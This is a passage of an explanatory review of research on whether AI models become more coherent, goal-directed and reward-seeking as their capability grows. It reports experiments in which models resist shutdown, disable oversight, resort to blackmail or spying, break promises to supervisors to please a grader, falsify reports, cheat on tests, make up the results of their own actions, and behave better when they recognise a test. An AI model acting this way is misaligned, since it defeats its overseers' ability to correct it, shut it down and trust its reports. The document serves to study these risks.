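| A 90% of the time, B 10% of the time | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, which has up to 32 billion parameters, all released in 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and a questionnaire about topics such as self-preservation. Each model attempted each task about 30 times.

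The clearest finding is that more of a model's error came from variance on questions that made it reason for longer and on tasks that took it more actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones, the longer ones had much higher error-incoherence and similar accuracy. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes error-incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when an attempt has already gone wrong. Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

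Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions, but more scattered errors on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

### What the measure leaves out

Error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, half from bias and half from variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.10, of which 80% is variance. Bias falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.20 to 0.08. The larger model is closer to the ideal on both measures, but its error-incoherence is 80%, compared with 50% for the small model.

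In the table above, the best model also has the highest error-incoherence. When a question has only one tempting wrong answer, error-incoherence on that question equals the share of right answers, so it rises whenever the model does better. This relationship doesn't explain all the results, though, since error-incoherence fell on easy questions as the models improved. That happens when most of the remaining errors come from a few questions that the model gets wrong every time.

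Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. But the networks' steps involved no randomness, so the variance came from the different starting points around the bowl. A network that always stopped a tenth of the way short of the bottom, whichever side it came from, would have almost no bias. Nearly all its error would count as variance, even though it made the same mistake every time.

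Hägele and colleagues offer two reasons to expect scattered errors from capable systems. The first is that small random errors add up over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them, much as harmful changes accumulate in self-modifying agents. Averaging $E$ answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about $1/E$ of the original, but a system acting in the world often can't repeat an action many times and average the results. The second reason is that systems which optimise a fixed goal are vanishingly rare among all possible systems that move from one state to the next. This reason seems weaker, because training finds systems that write working software even though they are vanishingly rare too.

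Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail like an industrial accident than by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Their results count against the forecast that inconsistency will disappear as models grow, at least on hard tasks, but not against the weaker claim, because total error kept falling. The results come from tasks with a clear right answer, where the training goal and the intended goal were nearly the same. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, both variance and departures from the training goal will shrink as capability grows. The main source of error would then be the mistake in the training goal, and the AI would steadily pursue the wrong goal.

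### Do models try as hard as they can?

A model might do a task badly because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

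Here $R_\pi$ is how well the model does, $R_{\pi_0}$ is how well it would do by acting at random, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ is how well it could do if it made full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means the model does the best it can, even if that isn't very good. Such a score is closer to bounded optimality than to perfect rationality.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement is off by about 10%, so the model should measure every block several times. To find out how well it can measure, the researchers also ask it only to estimate the height of a single block. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 17.3 centimetres but only reaches 16.5, its score is 1.5 divided by 2.3, or about 0.65.

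The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their capabilities, even though no task involved more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it fell well short of what it could do.

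The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But that order had little to do with how well they performed. For example, GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified set of towers when that was its only task, but no better than other models when it also had to plan them. So this study gives little support to the idea that goal-directedness even tends to rise with capability.

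The study has two large gaps, however. The researchers had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the results of their own actions, and most leading models now reason this way. Developers may also have trained models to finish quickly and answer briefly. A model with those goals could be perfectly rational to measure each block only once, and its low score would show only that the goal in the prompt wasn't its only goal.

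*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language-model agent coped well with changes that left a task equally hard and with goals that required intermediate steps. But its behavior was also affected by things that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task, which a perfectly rational agent would ignore. The experiment covered only one agent, so it doesn't tell us whether more capable agents are less easily distracted.

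### Siding with the grader

Developers give their models a great deal of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic *grader* scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its users want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

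In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs to test whether it was following its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on about 9,000 invented documents each. One copy might read that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code while the company's leadership prefers double ones, and the other copy would read the reverse. If both copies then write code in the style that their own grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents have to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences, because otherwise a model that aimed only to please its users might assume that they liked whatever the grader liked.

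The researchers first tried the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but on three of the four tests it wrongly indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader whenever the documents set it against users, leadership or European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three against each other. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and smaller and less certain on the other two.

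In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
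| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was less honest than the early one in the first case and more honest in the second, and the gap between the two cases grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Further training had made the model's behaviour depend much more on one factor, the grader's supposed preference. The late version also responded more strongly in a second test, which involved falsifying reports.

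This is some of the best evidence that training can make a system more coherent, and it supports the limit argument as a claim about a tendency. The tendency is not reassuring, however, because an analyst would have predicted the late version's behaviour quite well by assuming that it was maximising reward, but wrongly by assuming that it was pursuing its developers' goals. Many theoretical results about control, including those on reward tampering, concern agents that maximise reward.

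The evidence comes from one training run, though, and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt in December 2026 to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. So reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result, and nobody yet knows how much depends on the amount of training, the kind of tasks or the model.

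Højmark and colleagues also studied models that others had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to only 15 points.

They also list signs of similar behaviour in models from 2026. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of grading even though it had not mentioned it. Claude Fable 5's internal distinction between tasks that were easy to cheat on and other tasks grew during training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. These are observations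 of different things in different models, so they can't establish a trend.

### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Training can strengthen a habit that nobody rewards, if the habit tends to appear in answers that succeed. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and that 60% of those succeed, compared with 40% of the others. If training simply copied the successful answers, 60% of the next batch would sound confident, and about 69% of the batch after that. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to predict such changes. The equation worked in a small artificial example, where traits that went along with reward became more common and traits that went against it became rarer. The paper also tests it on small language models. A trait that never appears in any answer can't spread this way, however useful it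 would be.

When training tasks are varied, training has more chances to reinforce general habits than narrow ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 training attempts. One trick works on only one kind of task, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards works on every kind. If all the attempts are at that one kind of task, training has 1,000 chances to reinforce either one. If the attempts are split equally among ten kinds, including that one, training has only 100 chances to reinforce the trick but still has 1,000 to reinforce the strategy.

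Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, formalises this kind of reasoning. Their framework measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and they tested it on several training methods and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking also prevails if training is varied enough, however rare it is at the start. The variety needed grows roughly as a power of its initial rarity.

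Training on many kinds of task is a better reason to expect a tendency towards coherence than the threat of exploitation by clever traders, because developers actually train their models this way. A model with one strategy for all its tasks is more coherent than a model with a separate trick for each. Seeking reward is one such general strategy, but trying to do what the user asked also works on nearly every task if the grader is accurate. Which of the two spreads faster should depend on how often the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit, and on how often the model happens to try each strategy early in training. Neither strategy requires a model to be perfectly rational.

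### Do more capable models protect themselves?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to compare futures in which their own preferences had changed, such as one in which a model came to prefer the kayak to the $500,000. More capable models gave lower rankings to futures that would reverse their strongest preferences. This fits Omohundro's prediction that systems will protect their goals, but it is only a tendency in how models answer a questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show models actively resisting changes.

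Other researchers have tested what models do. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews experiments by Anthropic and two research organisations, Apollo Research and Palisade Research:

| Who and when | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, December 2024 | o1 | Tried to disable its oversight in about 5% of tests when told to pursue a goal strongly, and in under 1% without that instruction |
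| Palisade Research, May 2025 | o3 | Resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when told to allow it |
| Palisade Research, May 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Accepted shutdown almost every time |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | 16 models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4 | Most resorted to blackmail, spying or something similar when they had no harmless way to reach their goal |
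| Palisade Research, October 2025 | Grok 4 | Resisted shutdown about 90% of the time despite a firm instruction to allow it |

The researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic had not seen anything like the blackmail in real use. Apollo Research described its tests as measuring whether o1 could scheme, not whether it was inclined to. Even so, the results confirm the basic point of the coffee-fetching robot example. Some current models will act to prevent a shutdown that would interrupt their task, even though they are far from perfectly rational.

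The results don't show that self-protection grows with capability. In the same test, o3 usually resisted and the Claude and Gemini models hardly ever did. This suggests differences in how companies train their models, which fits Krueger's suspicion that rationality is partly a design choice. A single instruction also cut o3's resistance by more than 90%. If o3 had a fixed goal of finishing its task no matter what, the instruction should have made no difference, so it must have given some weight to what people told it.

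Further training can also reduce the behaviour. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail in one of its tests from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models blackmail rarely or never in the original test, though they are more capable than Claude Opus 4. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of the trend the forecast implies. But Anthropic found other problems in tests of agents working alone, such as secretly altering code and helping a user commit fraud.

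The trend may also be misleading. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning than when it treated it as a test. A model that had learned to please graders would also behave well in any test it recognised. To find out whether a model has stopped protecting itself or has only learned when to do so, researchers would have to change what it believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did for honesty, and see whether its behaviour changes.
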